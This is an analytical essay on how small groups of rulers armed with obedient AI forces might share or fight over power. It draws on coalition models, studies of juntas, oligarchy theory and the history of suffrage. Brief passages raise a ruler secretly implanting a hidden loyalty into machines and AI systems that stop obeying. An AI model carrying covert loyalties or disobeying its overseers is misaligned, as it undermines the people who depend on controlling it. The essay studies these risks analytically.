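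AI could also remove a limit on how much a dictator can delegate. In a blog post, the political scientist Scott Gehlbach explains why some autocrats have no right-hand man. A capable deputy can help extract wealth and control the economy, but he may also seize the spoils, and this danger grows when power is very profitable. Dictators who do appoint deputies therefore tend to avoid both the least and the most competent candidates, which Gehlbach calls the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's right-hand man. If a ruler had an AI system that reliably obeyed him, it could be as competent as he liked without this risk, and he would lose one of his main reasons for keeping human partners.

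The end of any threat from the population might also push a small group towards a single ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater danger to them, and narrow access to power when elites are. They test this by first estimating the risks of revolution and of a coup, using information such as the leader's health. If machines made revolution impossible, only the danger from elites would remain, and on this theory the leader would have a reason to narrow access to power and none to widen it. This extrapolates well beyond their data, since the leaders they studied faced both dangers.

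### Whether the evidence is only about followers

The main objection to applying these findings to rulers without constituencies is that all the leaders studied rose by winning over officers and officials. As the party's general secretary, Stalin controlled appointments, and the officials he promoted voted his way at party meetings. In the worked example, too, the dictator became safer by buying loyal officers, and his allies would have needed officers of their own to remove him. The data may therefore mostly measure how well leaders compete for followers. If so, we can learn almost nothing from Svolik's 205 coups about how often rulers with private armies of machines would remove one another.

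The objection is strong against the numbers but weaker against the model, which needs only hidden gains, unenforceable promises, and a leader whose gains make him harder to remove. Co-rulers with machines could face all three. But Svolik's dictator also starts with an advantage, because he manages something he shares with his allies. If each co-ruler kept his own machines, factories and guards, nobody would start with that advantage. If they pooled their forces to save the cost of separate armies, whoever managed the pool would be in much the same position as Stalin in the 1920s.

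Followers have also been a check on their leaders. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008), the central problem is that a leader is tempted to cheat the supporters who helped him to power. Potential supporters know this, so an absolute ruler can recruit few of them. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because they can then believe his promises. A leader's need for supporters therefore gives him a reason to accept limits on his power. A ruler who needed nobody's help would lack this reason, and his fellow rulers would have no wider body to appeal to if he started to take more power.

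In the Soviet Union, the Central Committee twice decided whether Nikita Khrushchev stayed in power. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, the small committee at the top of the party, tried to remove him, but the Central Committee, which had well over a hundred members, overruled them. In October 1964 the Presidium tried again, and the Central Committee let it remove him.

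## The view that fear of being next keeps several rulers in place

Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin to defeat Trotsky and were the next to fall. If they had foreseen this, they might have left Trotsky where he was. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006, revised 2008) modelled ruling groups whose members do foresee it. They found that several rulers can share power indefinitely without a court, a binding contract or any goodwill, because a ruler will not help to expel a colleague if he can see that he would go next.

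### From one ruler to three

Each member's power is a single number that everyone knows. Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the others, who lose everything. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power, and may then expel someone else by the same rule. Nobody can make a binding promise, so two members who agree to expel a third and then stop will stop only if neither gains by expelling the other.

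A ruling group is a self-enforcing coalition if no part of it can gain by expelling the rest, given the expulsions that might follow. To find out whether three rulers are safe from one another, we therefore first need to know which single rulers would be safe, and then which pairs would be.

A single ruler is safe because nobody is left to expel him. If two rulers have powers of 3 and 4, the stronger holds more than half of the total of 7, so he can expel the weaker and keep everything. The same is true of any two rulers whose powers are not exactly equal, even 3.99 and 4. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call pairs "generically" unstable, meaning that a pair is stable only if the two powers are exactly equal, and the smallest change would break that tie.

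Now suppose three rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and call each by his number. The total is 12, so an expulsion needs more than 6, which any two have together but none has alone. If 3 and 4 expelled 5, their shares would rise from 25% and 33% to 43% and 57%. But 4 would then be stronger than 3 and would expel him, so 3, who can foresee this, refuses to join. Neither 3 nor 4 will help 5 expel the other, because the helper would be left alone with a stronger ruler, so all three stay.

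The certainty that 4 would betray 3 protects 5. If 4 could bind himself to spare 3, the two would expel 5 at once. In this model, three rulers of roughly equal strength are safe because agreements are not binding, whereas Jackson and Morelli found no stable bargain among three equally strong countries even when agreements were binding.

Three rulers are safe as long as none is stronger than the other two together. Since pairs are almost never safe, Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that juntas and councils of three should be more common than those of two.

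### The danger of being the strongest

A fourth ruler with a power of 7.5 would be the strongest member of the group, but the other three would expel him. The group's total power would be 19.5, so an expulsion would need more than 9.75. They have 12 between them and already know they are safe from one another, so they can expel him without fear of being next.

The strong man, at 7.5, could try to bargain his way into a different trio. A group of 4, 5 and 7.5 would also be stable, because he would not outweigh the other two combined. But he would take the largest share, leaving 5 with 30% instead of the 42% that 5 gets in the trio with 3 and 4. The others therefore do better without him.

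The strongest member would have done better to give up some of his power beforehand. If he had cut it to 4.5, the stable trio with the least total power would have been 3, 4 and 4.5. They would have expelled the member with 5, and he would have kept 39% of everything instead of nothing. Any figure between 4 and 5 would have worked, though just under 5 would have been best for him. But the member with 5 has the same reason to give up power, so the two could end up each trying to be weaker than the other.

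He could also save himself by growing stronger. The other three have 12 between them, so at 11.9 they can still expel him and he loses everything, but at 12.1 he can expel them and take everything. A ruler at 7.5 therefore has good reason either to disarm or to build up fast enough to pass 12 before the others act. Building up would give him more, and disarming works only if the others believe he has done it. In the model, members of the ruling group can see each other's power exactly, but real rulers might suspect a hidden reserve.

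Military officers have sometimes insisted on a weak leader. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, describe Karen Remmer's research on officer-led autocracies in Latin America. Where officers ruled as a group, they often made the general who became dictator retire from active duty, so that he had less control over their careers. Augusto Pinochet, however, stayed on active duty in Chile and controlled the army's promotions and retirements for 16 years, and within a few years he had made the army highly loyal to him. Egorov and Sonin also cite an argument by Guriev and Sonin that oligarchs who need a leader to restrain their quarrels will usually choose a weak one, because they fear a strong one would take their property.

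### Stalin's heirs

A strong member can survive if those who could expel him fear one another more. Egorov and Sonin illustrate this with the Soviet leadership. They give Stalin 20 units of power, his former secret police chief Beria 10, Bulganin 5, Malenkov 4 and Khrushchev 3. Together, the four besides Stalin have 22 of the 42 units, just enough to expel him. But Beria would then have 10 units against the other three's 12, and they would expel him next, so Beria leaves Stalin alone. Stalin cannot expel anyone either. He needs an ally to reach a majority, but nobody will join him because after any expulsion he would outweigh all the remaining members combined.

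Stalin's death in March 1953 ended the balance. Three men who could not have acted against Beria while Stalin lived now had a majority, and his colleagues arrested him that June.

The example fits the events up to that point because Egorov and Sonin chose the numbers to fit them. Later events are a better test, and the model predicts them badly. Members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 should have been safe, but Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955, less than two years after Beria's arrest. Bulganin succeeded him and lost the post to Khrushchev in 1958. The model assumes that the members' relative strength stays the same, but Khrushchev had used his control of party appointments to gain power in the meantime.

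### What the fear depends on

The argument depends on rulers thinking ahead. If 3 and 4 consider only the next step, they expel 5. Then 4, a ruler of middling strength, expels 3 and ends up alone. This resembles the shrinking group that Tullock described.

The rulers also have to care enough about the future. By joining ruler 4, ruler 3 would gain a larger share for a while and then lose everything. If he values each year's share 5% less than the previous year's, ruler 4 would have to let him stay for more than about 17 years to make joining worthwhile. An eighty-year-old ruler might reasonably accept that risk, because he would probably die before ruler 4 turned on him.

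A more serious weakness is that the model assumes the stronger side always wins, so 4 is sure to defeat 3 despite having only a slight majority. Real fights are less predictable. If 3's chance of beating 4 matched his share of their combined power, it would be three in seven. Helping to expel 5 would then give him 43% of the total on average, compared with the 25% he has now. A ruler who cared only about the average would join, and the group of three would collapse.

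The arrangement could survive if ruler 3 were cautious. If he valued a share at its square root, keeping a quarter of everything would be worth 0.5 to him and the gamble only 0.43, so he would refuse. Fear of being next therefore restrains rulers who mainly want to keep what they have more effectively than those for whom twice as much is always twice as good.

Ruler 3 must also know that he is the weaker of the two plotters. If their powers are 3.9 and 4.1 and each thinks he is the stronger, neither will fear the other, and they will expel the remaining ruler together.

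Changes in strength can weaken the fear or let a ruler exploit it. If everyone can see that 5 will soon pass 7 and be able to expel both of the others, refusing to help 4 no longer protects 3. He will lose everything either way, so he may as well help 4 and take the larger share while it lasts. If 5 grows secretly, the other two stay loyal out of fear of each other until he is too strong to remove, so the fear also protects a ruler who is cheating. These conditions suit Svolik's dictator, who takes power from his allies in small steps. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines the related question of why coalitions strong enough to resist a leader's power grab fail to do so, and fear of the next round is one possible answer.

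The result also depends on pairs being unstable, which is not always the case. Egorov and Sonin give a second example in which members of an oligarchy have one vote each and need a majority to expel anyone. Two members can only deadlock, so a pair is safe, and any two of three members can therefore expel the third without fear. Four members are safe because three who expelled the fourth would then be at risk themselves. The stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But if the members' powers differ even slightly, the stronger of two can expel the other, and the stable sizes for roughly equal members become 1, 3, 7 and 15.

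Strong defences have a similar effect. Suppose that expelling someone takes more than 60% of the group's power instead of just over half. Ruler 5 has only 56% of the combined power of rulers 4 and 5, so neither could expel the other if they were the only two left. Together they hold 75% of the power in the group of three, so they can safely expel 3. Making expulsion harder, though it seems to protect everyone, would in this case lead to the weakest member's expulsion.

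### Evidence from governments that share power

Newson and Trebbi (2018), who studied elites in China and sub-Saharan Africa, rejected the "winner-take-all" description of authoritarian politics. Egorov and Sonin cite them along with a study of Stalin's last decade by the historians Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk, who thought a balance of power described it best. Gorlizki and Khlevniuk found that even Stalin had to put together a temporary coalition before he could act. Khlevniuk also counted Stalin's rule as the only dictatorship in Soviet history, so what looks like one-man rule may involve a good deal of bargaining.

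*How Is Power Shared in Africa?* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2015) used the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence to measure how African governments distributed power. Ruling coalitions were surprisingly large, and ethnic groups held posts in proportion to their share of the population, even among the most powerful ministries. This resembles the model's rule that members share the spoils by weight, except that the weight here is population. The paper explains the pattern partly by the threat of revolution from groups left out of government and partly by the threat of coups from those inside it. Rulers with obedient machines would have no reason to fear a revolution, so a ruling group that kept members only to prevent one would shrink.

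Francois, Trebbi and Xiao (2023), in *Factions in Nondemocracies*, used biographies of members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and of provincial leaders. They found systematic balancing between factions at different levels of the party, and that faction members had a substantial advantage in promotion. Mutual fear would produce such a balance, but so could a leader who deliberately played the factions off against each other. The factions also consist of followers, who expect promotion in return for their support.

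Juntas are a closer match for a handful of armed rulers, and they tend to be unstable. Geddes and her co-authors use "military regime" for rule by a group of officers who can limit the dictator, and "military strongman" for an officer whom no one limits. Military regimes do not last as long as democracies or other kinds of dictatorship. Their leaders also lose power more often, usually to fellow officers, and the regimes are less likely than other autocracies to survive a crisis or a split in the ruling group. *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* finds this insecurity under shared rule but not under strongmen.

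Because these comparisons are between shared rule and one-man rule, they don't test the prediction that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. They do show that armed men who share power often remove their leader, which should rarely happen in a self-enforcing group.

The fragility of juntas is harder to apply to rulers without constituencies because of how juntas end. According to the same study, shared military rule is fragile because it is more likely to give way to democracy, not to another dictatorship. This is also a problem for Tullock, although a junta that slowly became one man's regime might not count as a change of regime in such data. Geddes and her co-authors explain that officers value the unity of the army and may negotiate a return to the barracks when political quarrels threaten to split it. They give up office but keep their careers and their weapons.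 A ruler whose position rested entirely on his own machines would have no army to return to, and if he gave up the machines he would be at the mercy of the others. Rulers who quarrelled would therefore have to live with one another or fight.

Followers also seem to make military rule last longer. Geddes and colleagues report that dictators who seized power by force later created a civilian party or allied with an existing one about 60% of the time, and that regimes whose military leaders created a party survived on average three times longer than those without one. Stronger regimes may find it easier to build parties. But if the parties themselves made the regimes more stable, a ruling group without supporters would lose that protection, and only its members' fear of one another would hold it together.

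### Three, four or five rulers with AI forces

A ruling group armed with obedient machines would resemble the model more than any junta has in one respect, because each ruler's strength would come mostly from what he owned and he would not have to persuade officers to follow him against a colleague. The table applies the model's majority rule to some hypothetical groups of this kind. No such group has existed, so these results are untested.

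| Group | Powers | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| Three, roughly equal | 10, 11, 12 | All three |
| Three, one dominant | 10, 11, 22 | The strongest alone |
| Four, roughly equal | 10, 11, 12, 13 | The three weakest |
| Four, steeply ranked | 10, 20, 40, 65 | All four |
| Five, roughly equal | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | The three weakest |
| Five, steeply ranked | 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five |

Four or five roughly equal rulers would be reduced to the weakest three, so each would want to look weaker than he was or gain a majority before the others noticed. No group in the table ends with two. Groups of four or five survive intact only if their members are very unequal in particular ways. For four rulers, the second strongest must outweigh the two weakest together, and the strongest must outweigh the next two together but not all three of the others. If the strongest of the steeply ranked four fell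 from 65 to 59, he could form a safe trio with the rulers with 20 and 40, making the four unstable.

AI might make rulers more like the far-sighted ones in the model. An AI adviser that worked out the whole sequence of expulsions could have warned Zinoviev and Kamenev what would follow Trotsky's defeat. But it would need good estimates of every ruler's strength, and these are harder to make when that strength lies in software, which is easier to hide than an army.

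Machines might also invalidate the assumption that victory leaves the victors' relative strength unchanged. In the model, the survivors divide a defeated ruler's power in proportion to their own, so 4 is still stronger than 3 after they expel 5. An army of machines might instead go intact to whoever seized control of it first. If 3 did, he would have 8 units against 4, and if 4 did, he would have 9 against 3. Each might expect to be quicker, in which case both would agree to attack 5.

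## How armed oligarchs have lived side by side

In coalition models, each ruler has a fixed amount of power that everyone can see. Rich men with private armies have had to live beside one another knowing much less about each other's power. *Oligarchy* (2011), by the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, compares many of them, with cases from ancient chiefdoms to present-day Indonesia. These men all had followers, but also rivals of roughly equal strength, and often no court had authority over them.

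Winters defines oligarchs as people who control enormous wealth and can use it to protect that wealth or their position. He calls oligarchy "the politics of wealth defense", which goes on whether or not the rich hold office. His chapter *Ruling Oligarchies* distinguishes threats from the have-nots below, from a ruler or state above, and from other oligarchs. The last kind, lateral threats, has been among the greatest dangers to oligarchs since the first unequal societies.

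How oligarchs respond to these threats depends mainly on whether they hold the weapons themselves and whether they defend their wealth individually or through shared institutions. Winters uses these two distinctions to define four types of oligarchy.

| Type | Who holds the weapons | What keeps order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch | Fear of retaliation | Appalachian feuds |
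| Ruling | Each oligarch, or a force they direct together | A pact among the members | The American Mafia, the Roman Republic |
| Sultanistic | One ruler | That ruler's decisions | Indonesia under Suharto |
| Civil | An impersonal state | Courts and police | The United States, Singapore |

Real cases often fall between the types. Winters places ancient Athens, for instance, partway between ruling and civil oligarchy.

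### Feuds and the Mafia Commission

Warring oligarchy is the oldest type of oligarchy. In *Warring Oligarchies*, Winters argues that warlords existed long before the first kingdoms and helped to create private wealth in the first place, so they are not only a product of state collapse. In Balkinization's *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011), the law professor Andrew Koppelman summarises a much later example from Appalachia, in the eastern United States, where local elites fought for control of mining and timber wealth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

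In the best-known feud, the Hatfields of West Virginia and the McCoys of Kentucky armed their own relatives and employees. They had no standing agreement, and each side answered killings with more killings. On New Year's Day 1888 a Hatfield party burned the McCoys' house and killed two of the family's children. Kentucky sent men over the border to seize suspects, the US Supreme Court allowed the trials to go ahead, and in February 1890 Kentucky hanged one of the attackers. The feud then died down. Wealth explains only part of the feud, since the families had also quarrelled over who owned a hog.

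In 1931, after a war between New York gangs, Lucky Luciano and other American Mafia bosses set up the Commission, a council of the five New York families and the gangs of Chicago and Buffalo. Every family kept its own gunmen, but the members agreed to settle disputes in the council and not to kill a boss without its permission.

The punishments imposed by the Mafia's Commission ranged from a fine to death. In the early 1960s it learned that Joseph Bonanno and Joseph Magliocco had plotted to murder two other bosses. Magliocco confessed, so the Commission only fined him and made him retire. Bonanno refused to appear, and the Commission deposed him, which led to several years of fighting inside his family. In 1985 John Gotti had his own boss, Paul Castellano, shot without permission and took his place. Other bosses responded with a car bomb that killed Gotti's deputy. Federal prosecutors had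 by then charged the Commission's leaders. A jury convicted them in 1986, and the Commission lost most of its authority.

The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* (2020), which applies Winters's theory to Lebanon, calls pacts between armed oligarchs "highly unstable" and gives the American and Italian Mafia commissions as its main examples. Yet the American commission lasted more than fifty years. Its bosses were often killed, but New York still had five families when it ended because each family had men ready to replace a dead leader. Rulers without followers would have had no such replacements, so the same number of murders would soon have emptied their council.

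### Rome, Venice and Siena

According to The Public Source, ruling oligarchies lasted longer where the oligarchs were less directly involved in the violence. Rome is a good example. Hägel (2012), in *Billionaires*, a mostly critical review of Winters's book for the French site La Vie des idées, thinks Winters's theory fits the Roman Republic quite well. The Republic's complicated rules served mainly to stop any one oligarch from ruling alone, while all of them kept the income from estates worked by slaves. Two consuls held office for one year, and each could block the other. The rules also limited the use of force inside the city and decided who commanded the armies.

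The system failed once generals such as Julius Caesar gained personal command of large parts of the army. Soldiers had come to depend on their generals for land when they retired, and they followed Caesar across the Rubicon into Italy in 49 BC, although the law forbade him to bring them. Rome went from a ruling oligarchy to a series of sultanistic oligarchies.

Italian city-states took the idea of limited terms further. From 1287 to 1355 a council of nine governed Siena. Its members, mostly merchants and bankers, served for two months and then had to wait twenty months before serving again. The nobles it had excluded eventually joined with commoners to overthrow it. In Venice, the nobles elected the doge, their head of state, for life but surrounded him with councils. In 1355 Doge Marino Falier plotted with commoners to make himself a real prince, and his fellow nobles had him beheaded within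 days. Their republic lasted until Napoleon's invasion in 1797.

### Suharto's Indonesia

Indonesia's rich never had private armies to give up. In *Who will tame the oligarchs?*, Winters explains that they first appeared under General Suharto, who ruled for about three decades and created them "practically out of nothing". Suharto, whom Winters compares to a Mafia godfather, could ruin any man, however rich. The courts were too weak to protect businesses or enforce contracts, so anyone who wanted to do either needed access to Suharto or the people around him.

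Suharto's rule gave the oligarchs predictable protection from one another until his children grew up. The children and their friends began to seize shares in other people's businesses, and Suharto would not stop them. Even powerful generals could get into trouble for raising the subject. Shortly before the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Suharto began grooming some of his children as successors. When protests broke out, the oligarchs stepped aside and let him fall, and almost all of them kept their fortunes.

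The behavior of Indonesia's oligarchs after Suharto fell is better evidence about disarmament than anything during his reign. The country had lost its arbiter, and the richest could buy court rulings. Philippine oligarchs in a similar position used militias against one another. Indonesia's competed with money, newspapers and party posts, and Winters attributes this orderliness to their being unarmed. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Indonesia still had a national army, which would probably have opposed private armies.

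### The United States and Singapore

In civil oligarchies the rich are unarmed and don't need to govern. Winters, in *Civil Oligarchies*, calls this the most important change in oligarchy's history. Over several centuries oligarchs submitted to law, and in exchange the state turned their claims to property into rights that it enforced against everyone, including other oligarchs. This arrangement doesn't require democracy. By Winters's account, Singapore has strong, independent courts without democracy, while Indonesia after 1998 had a lively democracy but no law that could restrain the powerful. Singapore is the more useful case for rulers without constituencies because it suggests that rich people can live under impersonal rules even without voters to insist on them.

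Disarmed oligarchs still have to fear the state that protects them, chiefly because it can tax them. *Oligarchy and Democracy* (Winters, The American Interest, 2011) describes how rich Americans resisted taxation. The top rate of federal income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and the tax fell almost entirely on the rich. Many stopped filing returns. In 1921 those with incomes above $1 million filed at a tenth of the 1916 rate, while the well-off who could not afford the lawyers filed more. Congress cut taxes on the rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and they began to file again.

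The state could stop any single oligarch from defying it by force, but it could not stop all of them from using accountants to resist it. They had little need to conspire, because each had the same reason to resist and enough money to do so alone.

### Objections to the theory

The most damaging criticism, made by Hägel, is that Winters assumes without proof that early warlords mainly wanted to defend their wealth. The chiefs Winters describes in ancient Denmark, Peru, Hawaii and Ireland had both riches and power, but they may have wanted riches in order to stay powerful and alive. If rulers with AI fight to protect their wealth, great abundance should calm them, but if they value wealth for the power it brings, they would have as much reason as ever to fear a stronger neighbour.

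Other reviewers think the theory leaves out too much. Mietzner, in *Power politics*, finds Winters persuasive on Suharto but sees little evidence that oligarchs have "ruled" Indonesia since. He also notes that the book hardly mentions ideology, even though Indonesians are divided over the place of Islam in the state. Bakker (2016) reviewed a collection in which Mietzner and two others call for an approach that includes more kinds of power and more actors. Koppelman, who admires the book, says it can't explain why the American rich have pushed for so much more than the Scandinavian rich, since both live in civil oligarchies. Hägel adds that Winters offers no theory of when one type of oligarchy gives way to another, which anyone would need to predict the future of a ruling group.

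It is also unclear whether rulers armed by AI would be oligarchs. In Revista Foro's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters classed dictators, warlords and heads of drug cartels as elites, and reserved "oligarch" for people whose power comes from wealth, though the same person can be both. A co-ruler who owned the data centres and robot factories would count as an oligarch. A president who only held the command codes would not, and Winters's findings about wealth may apply less to him.

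### Technology owners today

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen (2025) applies the typology to the men who control the largest American technology companies and finds that they combine features of three types. Like civil oligarchs, they pay taxes, file corporate disclosures and keep no standing armies. Many are closer to sultans inside their companies, because special shares give the founder most of the votes even if he owns a fraction of the stock. Like ruling oligarchs, they cooperate on a few matters, such as removing the most troubling online content, and occasionally attack one another. Cohen cites, for example, Apple's restriction on tracking by apps, which hurt Facebook. Such attacks have caused financial losses but no deaths, probably in part because both sides are subject to armed states.

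Writers disagree about whether states will remain in control of oligarchs. *Twilight of the oligarchs* (2026) argues against treating billionaires as a single group, because their income comes from different sources and they constantly fight each other, and predicts that governments will reassert control over them through coercion and legal pressure. *The Great Compression* (2026) argues that AI and the breakdown of the international order could produce a stable "neo-feudal" system under a tiny class of infrastructure owners. Winters's work gives some reason to doubt that such a system would be stable, since he treats medieval lords as warring oligarchs. He told Democracy Now! in 2026 that "very, very few people" control AI and that extreme inequality combined with mass unemployment could destabilise society. That danger comes from the wider population, and obedient machines might remove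 it.

### If the people below are no longer a danger

Oligarchs have often held together because they feared the same people. A slave revolt threatened every Roman landowner, and two landowners at war with each other would have found it harder to put one down. Such a shared threat can widen the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both rivals prefer to fighting. Suppose again that A would win a fight with B six times in ten and that each would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting. Both would then prefer peace if A's share were between 0.5 and 0.7. If a fight also carried a 30% chance that the people below would overthrow them both, it would be worth only 0.32 to A and 0.18 to B, and both would prefer any share for A between 0.32 and 0.82. Machines that made revolt impossible would reduce the width of the range from 0.5 back to 0.2.

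The Roman historian Sallust made a similar argument about foreign enemies. He blamed the Republic's civil strife on the destruction of Carthage in 146 BC, which freed the nobles from the fear that had united them. He wrote a century later and had served under Caesar, so he was hardly neutral. The people below have also divided oligarchs as well as uniting them, since Caesar turned to soldiers and Falier to commoners for help against other nobles. A ruling group armed with machines would also lose that source of division. Its members would still be threats to one another, but they might find a new common danger in a foreign state or in AI systems that stopped obeying.

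### Disarmament that others can see

In Winters's cases, peace has usually lasted longer when oligarchs handed over at least some of their weapons. It helped that their neighbours could check this. In 1250 a new popular government in Florence ordered the great families to cut their fortified towers down to about 29 metres, and anyone in the street could see whether they had. A Roman general who brought troops over the Rubicon was plainly in rebellion. Neighbours would see no such sign if a co-ruler kept a spare copy of the software that controls the robots, and his factories could probably make either tractors or weapons.

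Secrecy also becomes more dangerous as forces shrink. Suppose two rulers have 100 units of force each, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of the total. If one of them hides another 15 units, his chance rises from 50% to about 53%. If both have publicly cut to 10 units and one hides another 15, his chance rises to about 71%. Rulers who can't inspect one another's computers may therefore be safer with large arsenals than with small ones, despite the lesson of Winters's history.

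### Taking turns

Rome and Siena rotated offices so that every leading man had a chance to hold one, but not for long enough to make it his own. This worked as long as soldiers and clerks obeyed whoever held the office. Once the legions became loyal to particular generals, the one-year limit on the consulship no longer protected anyone.

Machines could make rotating command safer than it was with legions, because their designers could make them obey whoever held the office and ignore the person who had just left it. But a ruler with full control for two months might also use the time to give the machines a secret loyalty to himself, without his successor knowing. Rotation would be safer if the ruler in office could give the machines orders but not alter them, though the rulers would then have to trust whoever controlled the alterations.

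### A guarantor that no oligarch controls

Unarmed oligarchs need someone to protect them from one another, and that protector must be stronger than any of them. Suharto was strong enough, but nobody could protect the oligarchs from his family. After 1998, Indonesia's courts were too weak because the richest oligarchs could buy them.

Three co-rulers who wanted to disarm would have trouble finding anyone to give their weapons to. If one of them took charge of the weapons, he could rule the other two as a sultan. If they held the weapons jointly and could use them only when all three agreed, a ruler who broke the pact could veto his own punishment. If two votes were enough, any two could turn the weapons on the third, who would have no force of his own. A guarantor that none of the three commanded would avoid these problems, and some writers hope that an AI system could be one.

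American oligarchs relied on the state as their guarantor. Winters told Democracy Now! that the framers of the US Constitution deliberately included safeguards for the very rich of their day. But the state had its own soldiers and judges and millions of taxpayers, so it didn't depend on any one rich man's consent, although the rich together bent its tax laws in their favor. A ruling group that needed nobody outside itself would have no such independent body unless it built one.

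Disarmed oligarchs can also re-arm. In The American Interest, Winters writes that wealthy people re-arm or hire militias whenever modern states fail to protect property. Indonesia seems to be an exception, perhaps because its oligarchs found judges cheaper than gunmen. Raising a militia takes months of recruiting, which neighbours can notice. A ruler with automated factories might re-arm much faster, so a guarantor would have less time to detect him and act before he finished.

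## The view that rival rulers would bring outsiders back in

The fourth view is that rulers in conflict with each other would seek help from outsiders even in a world of obedient machines. Caesar turned to his soldiers, and Falier to the commoners of Venice, because each was in conflict with his own equals. A co-ruler who was losing a quarrel would likewise have to offer outsiders something in return for their help, so they could regain a voice in politics without threatening anyone.

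The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described the general mechanism in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) and *The Semisovereign People* (1960). If Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, he changes it whatever he does. Newcomers are very unlikely to help both sides equally. The winning side therefore wants to keep the fight private, because it can predict the result as long as nobody else takes part, while the losing side wants others to join. For example, an employee who can't win an argument with his employer joins a union, and a firm that loses to a competitor asks the government to step in.

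The loser may not like the results either. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes on the book, records his example of the American Democratic Party, whose rapid growth after 1932 set its old local organisations against the new members.

Schattschneider also argued that losers can appeal to a public authority only if it has enough power to intervene. Rulers who hold all the decisive force have no such authority above them, so a loser among them could appeal only to the crowd.

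### Cleisthenes and the Athenian people

In about 508 BC, soon after Athens got rid of its tyrants, two nobles, Cleisthenes and Isagoras, were competing for power. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), Cleisthenes was losing, so he took the common people, who had previously had no political rights, into his party. He reorganised the citizens into ten tribes instead of four, and with the people on his side he was far stronger than Isagoras.

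Herodotus says Isagoras then asked his friend Cleomenes, a king of Sparta, for help. Cleomenes demanded that Athens banish Cleisthenes, who slipped away. Cleomenes arrived with a small force, expelled seven hundred families Isagoras had named, and tried to dissolve the Council and give the offices of government to Isagoras's faction. The Council resisted, and the Athenians besieged the Spartans and Isagoras's supporters on the Acropolis. On the third day the Spartans left under a truce.

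The Athenian people won while Cleisthenes, who had courted them, was in exile, so their support was clearly worth having. But it was worth having because they could besiege the Acropolis, and Cleomenes had brought few men. They could not have done the same to a garrison of machines. A co-ruler in trouble might find it more useful to seek help from a foreign state, as Isagoras did from Sparta, if there were still one with forces of its own.

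### Elites that split over the vote

The spread of the vote in the nineteenth century provides more evidence, but scholars disagree about its cause. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. In their account, handouts were not enough because the poor could not be sure the handouts would continue, whereas the vote gave them a way to insist on it. If fear of revolt was the only reason, rulers whose machines could put down any revolt would have no reason to share power. Aidt and Franck contrast this explanation with one in which factions within the elite extend the vote because they expect to gain from it.

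*Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) models an elite divided between landowners and industrialists. Industrialists want the government to build railways and open markets, which landowners don't want to pay for. Each side looks for allies among people without the vote. Industrialists favour giving the vote to skilled urban workers, and landowners may go further and give it to peasants, if they expect peasants to vote as their landlords do.

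Bismarck, the conservative prime minister of Prussia, introduced votes for all men in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the German Empire in 1871. He hoped the new voters would outnumber the liberals, whose strongest support came from the urban economic elite. The workers' movement was still too small to force the change. Chilean conservatives extended the vote to poorer farmers in 1874 for similar reasons.

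But in some of the eleven countries that Llavador and Oxoby examine, divided elites took votes away. French conservatives removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, after their opponents had won 21 of 30 by-elections. Canada's Conservatives restricted the vote in 1885. Denmark's Liberals, in power after 1901, blocked an extension of the vote that would have helped the Social Democrats. When German socialists began to benefit from Bismarck's suffrage reform, he responded with laws against them. Rival elites gave outsiders the vote when one faction expected to benefit from how they would use it, and the outsiders' position became less safe when that changed.

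The elite might also want more voters to restrain its own politicians. In Lizzeri and Persico (2004), *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, politicians elected by a few people win by giving favours to swing voters, and the other members of the elite get nothing. If 100 people can vote and 20 of them are swing voters, a politician with £100,000 to spend can give each swing voter £5,000. If 10,000 people can vote and 2,000 are swing voters, he has only £50 for each, and a sewer that benefits everyone may win more votes. The 80 people who received no favours would therefore do better with the larger electorate, even if the newcomers could not force their way in.

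British public spending changed in roughly this way. Local government's share rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on the poor fell as a share of the economy for most of the century. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832 and spread beyond poor districts, so richer townspeople also needed sewers. Lizzeri and Persico argue that reform could have happened without fear of revolution, though they don't deny that this fear contributed.

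Three or four co-rulers would have little use for this solution. They could agree about sewers among themselves, and each could afford his own.

Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that democracy often comes from newly rich groups outside the government who want protection against an autocratic elite that could seize their property. A co-ruler whose colleagues were about to expel him would be in a similar position, and he might begin to favor courts and elected assemblies. But he would want them to protect his own property, and might not care whether they protected anyone else.

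Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter made the broadest claim about divided regimes when they argued in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986) that transitions away from dictatorship begin with divisions inside the regime, mainly between hard-liners, who want to keep it as it is, and soft-liners, who are readier to open it up. Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that they had almost no existing literature to draw on and mostly "ransacked" the case studies that other members of their project had written. Those cases were chosen because a transition happened, so they can't show how often a divided regime stays closed.

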